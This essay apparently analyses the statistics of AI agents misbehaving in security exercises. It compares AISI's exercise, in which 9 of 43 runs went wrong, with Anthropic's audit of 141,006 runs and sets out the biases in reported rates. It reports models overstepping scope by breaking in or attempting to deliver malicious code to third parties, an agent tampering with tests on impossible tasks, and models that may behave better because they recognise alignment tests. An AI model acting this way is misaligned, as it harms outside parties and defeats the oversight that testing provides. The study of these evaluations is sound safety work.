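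The 21% also averages over different conditions. AISI used an old and a new version of the simulated network, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make such behavior more likely, but adds that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Predicting the rate for a correctly configured exercise would require separate counts for the runs with and without the fault.

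AISI's decision to stop the exercise matters much less. It stopped because of what it had found, so the number of runs was not fixed in advance. Even if the ninth affected run had ended the exercise, Haldane's formula would give an estimate of 8/42, or 19%.

#### One in five and one in 23,500

The rate in AISI's exercise is about 4,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. Most of that gap could come from differences in which runs were counted. AISI's 43 runs all involved one model, a hard task and an open internet connection. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many models and exercises, and Claude may never have reached the internet in most of those runs.

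If all six affected runs in that search came from situations where 21% of runs go wrong, as in AISI's, then only about 6 / 0.21 ≈ 29 of the 141,006 runs would have been in such a situation. A behavior can be rare overall but common in particular situations, as with the agent that tampers with tests only on impossible tasks.

The comparison is rough, because only one of Anthropic's seven runs involved Mythos 5 and AISI's count includes milder actions than the break-ins Anthropic was searching for. But it helps explain why Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so none of the clean runs in those audits, however many there were, came from that kind of exercise.

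### A second laboratory's rebuilt scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published their follow-up on the same day in October. For the main evaluation, an automated pipeline generated 100 simulated security exercises, and the team ran each one two to five times per model. Every run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model was already stuck. The table gives the share of runs that reached the last of five stages, in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party. The last column repeats Anthropic's result for each model that Anthropic also tested.

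| Model | AISI: reached the last stage | AISI: runs | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 500 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 300 | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 200 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 500 | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 500 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 300 | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 300 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 500 | not tested |

With 100 different exercises, clustering adds limited uncertainty. The interval for Mythos 5 is 56% to 64% if all 500 runs are independent, and 50% to 69% if the five runs of each exercise always have the same outcome.

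Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 5 in both laboratories' tests, at 2.6 times the rate in Anthropic's and about 60 times the rate in AISI's. Different definitions explain part of the gap between these ratios, since a model can do something severely harmful without reaching AISI's last stage. The scenarios and auditors differed too, although both laboratories used versions of Petri. The ranking of the two models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much safer the newer Opus 5 is. Järviniemi and colleagues are also unsure how much of the improvement is real, because the newer Claude models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test.

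The Opus 4.8 figure is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early, when the model filled its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). These runs are *censored*, meaning that they showed no final-stage action before they ended but might have shown one had they continued. Counting them as clean biases the rate downward, so researchers should report how many runs ended early.

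Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.6% after 500, provided the runs are independent. If we count exercises instead of runs, 100 clean exercises are still compatible with about 3% of similar exercises producing the behavior under the same test. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that going further would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that cite practical obstacles could attack more often where an attack is easier, so GPT-5.5's zero may depend on how hard the simulation made it to attack.

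Opus 5 was the auditor and the grader, and it was also one of the eight models tested. Repeating a sample of runs with a different auditor and grader would show whether this overlap affected its score.

In these simulations, 60% of Mythos 5's runs were affected, compared with 21% in the real exercise, even though AISI applied a stricter criterion in the simulations. The higher rate is unsurprising because every simulated run begins with the model stuck.

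### Why an incident's own rate is too high

Published incident rates are inflated because researchers choose which exercises to study after an incident has occurred. If an exercise had gone well, nobody would have published its count.

Imagine many laboratories that each run an exercise n times, and suppose the true rate is p everywhere. Only those that see the behavior at least once investigate and report. The average rate among the reports is

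p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With 43 runs and a true rate of 0.1%, the reported rates average 2.4%, which is 24 times the true rate. With a true rate of 1%, they average 2.8%. With a true rate of 20%, they average 20%, because nearly every laboratory sees the behavior and reports it.

Selection bias is therefore severe for a single occurrence but negligible for nine in 43 runs. If the true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, the chance of nine or more occurrences in 43 runs would be about one in a billion, too small for any realistic number of unreported exercises to produce that result by luck. The agents' influence on one another is a much bigger problem for AISI's figure than selection.

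For a lone incident, the data set no lower limit on the rate at all. Given that at least one run shows the behavior, the chance that exactly one does is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ),

which approaches 1 as p approaches zero. For one occurrence in 43 runs, this chance is 58% if the true rate is 1 in 43 and almost 100% if it is one in a million. Once we allow for the reason anyone looked, the incident fits the tiny rate better.

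The remedy is to count the exercises that went well. Anthropic's overall rate does this, because the 141,006 runs it searched include all the clean ones Anthropic could identify. AISI has said it is auditing its past evaluations for comparable behavior. Any rate for AISI's testing as a whole should include the clean runs in its denominator, whatever the audit finds.

Investigators also select which transcripts to study after an incident. Anthropic chose the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs for its deepest analysis, and AISI's follow-up concentrated on the most severe attack. This is a sensible way to study what went wrong, but a rate measured by resampling the worst transcript applies only to that transcript, and the others may have left the model in a less dangerous position.

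### Tuning on some variants and measuring on others

The same bias enters when researchers choose scenarios by their results. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, examined the model's reasoning in the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most often in early testing. This choice suits a study of how the model reasons when it misbehaves, which requires runs with misbehavior, but it would bias an estimate of the misbehavior rate.

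Selecting scenarios for their high measured rates tends to overstate their true rates, because some scored high by luck. The same happens when a laboratory reports only its best scenario. If 100 scenarios all had a true rate of 32% and the laboratory ran each three times, the ten highest-scoring ones would average about 78%. New runs of the same ten would average about 32%.

When the scenarios differ in risk, rerunning the chosen ones removes only part of the bias. Suppose a laboratory has a procedure for writing scenarios based on an incident. One draft in ten has a 40% chance of producing the behavior and the others have a 2% chance, for an average of 5.8%. The laboratory writes 20 drafts, two of them high-risk, runs each five times, and keeps the one that shows the behavior most often. It could then report any of three rates.

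| Runs that the laboratory counts | Expected rate |
|---|---|
| The five runs that led it to choose the draft | about 52% |
| New runs of the chosen draft | 40% |
| New drafts written from the same recipe | 5.8% |

The first figure mixes the draft's real risk with the chance results that got it chosen, so it isn't a valid estimate of any rate. The second is a fair estimate for one scenario and a good basis for planning experiments on it. Only the third, which comes from a fresh batch in which every draft counts, estimates how often the behavior occurs in situations of this type.

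New scenarios also become less informative with reuse. Anthropic has made its three groups of scenarios a standard part of pre-release testing, and it now trains models on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding them for stopping. A later model may score near zero because it has learned to respect limits in general, or because it has learned to recognize this kind of exercise. One way to tell which is to test the model on variants that were not used in training or earlier rounds of testing.
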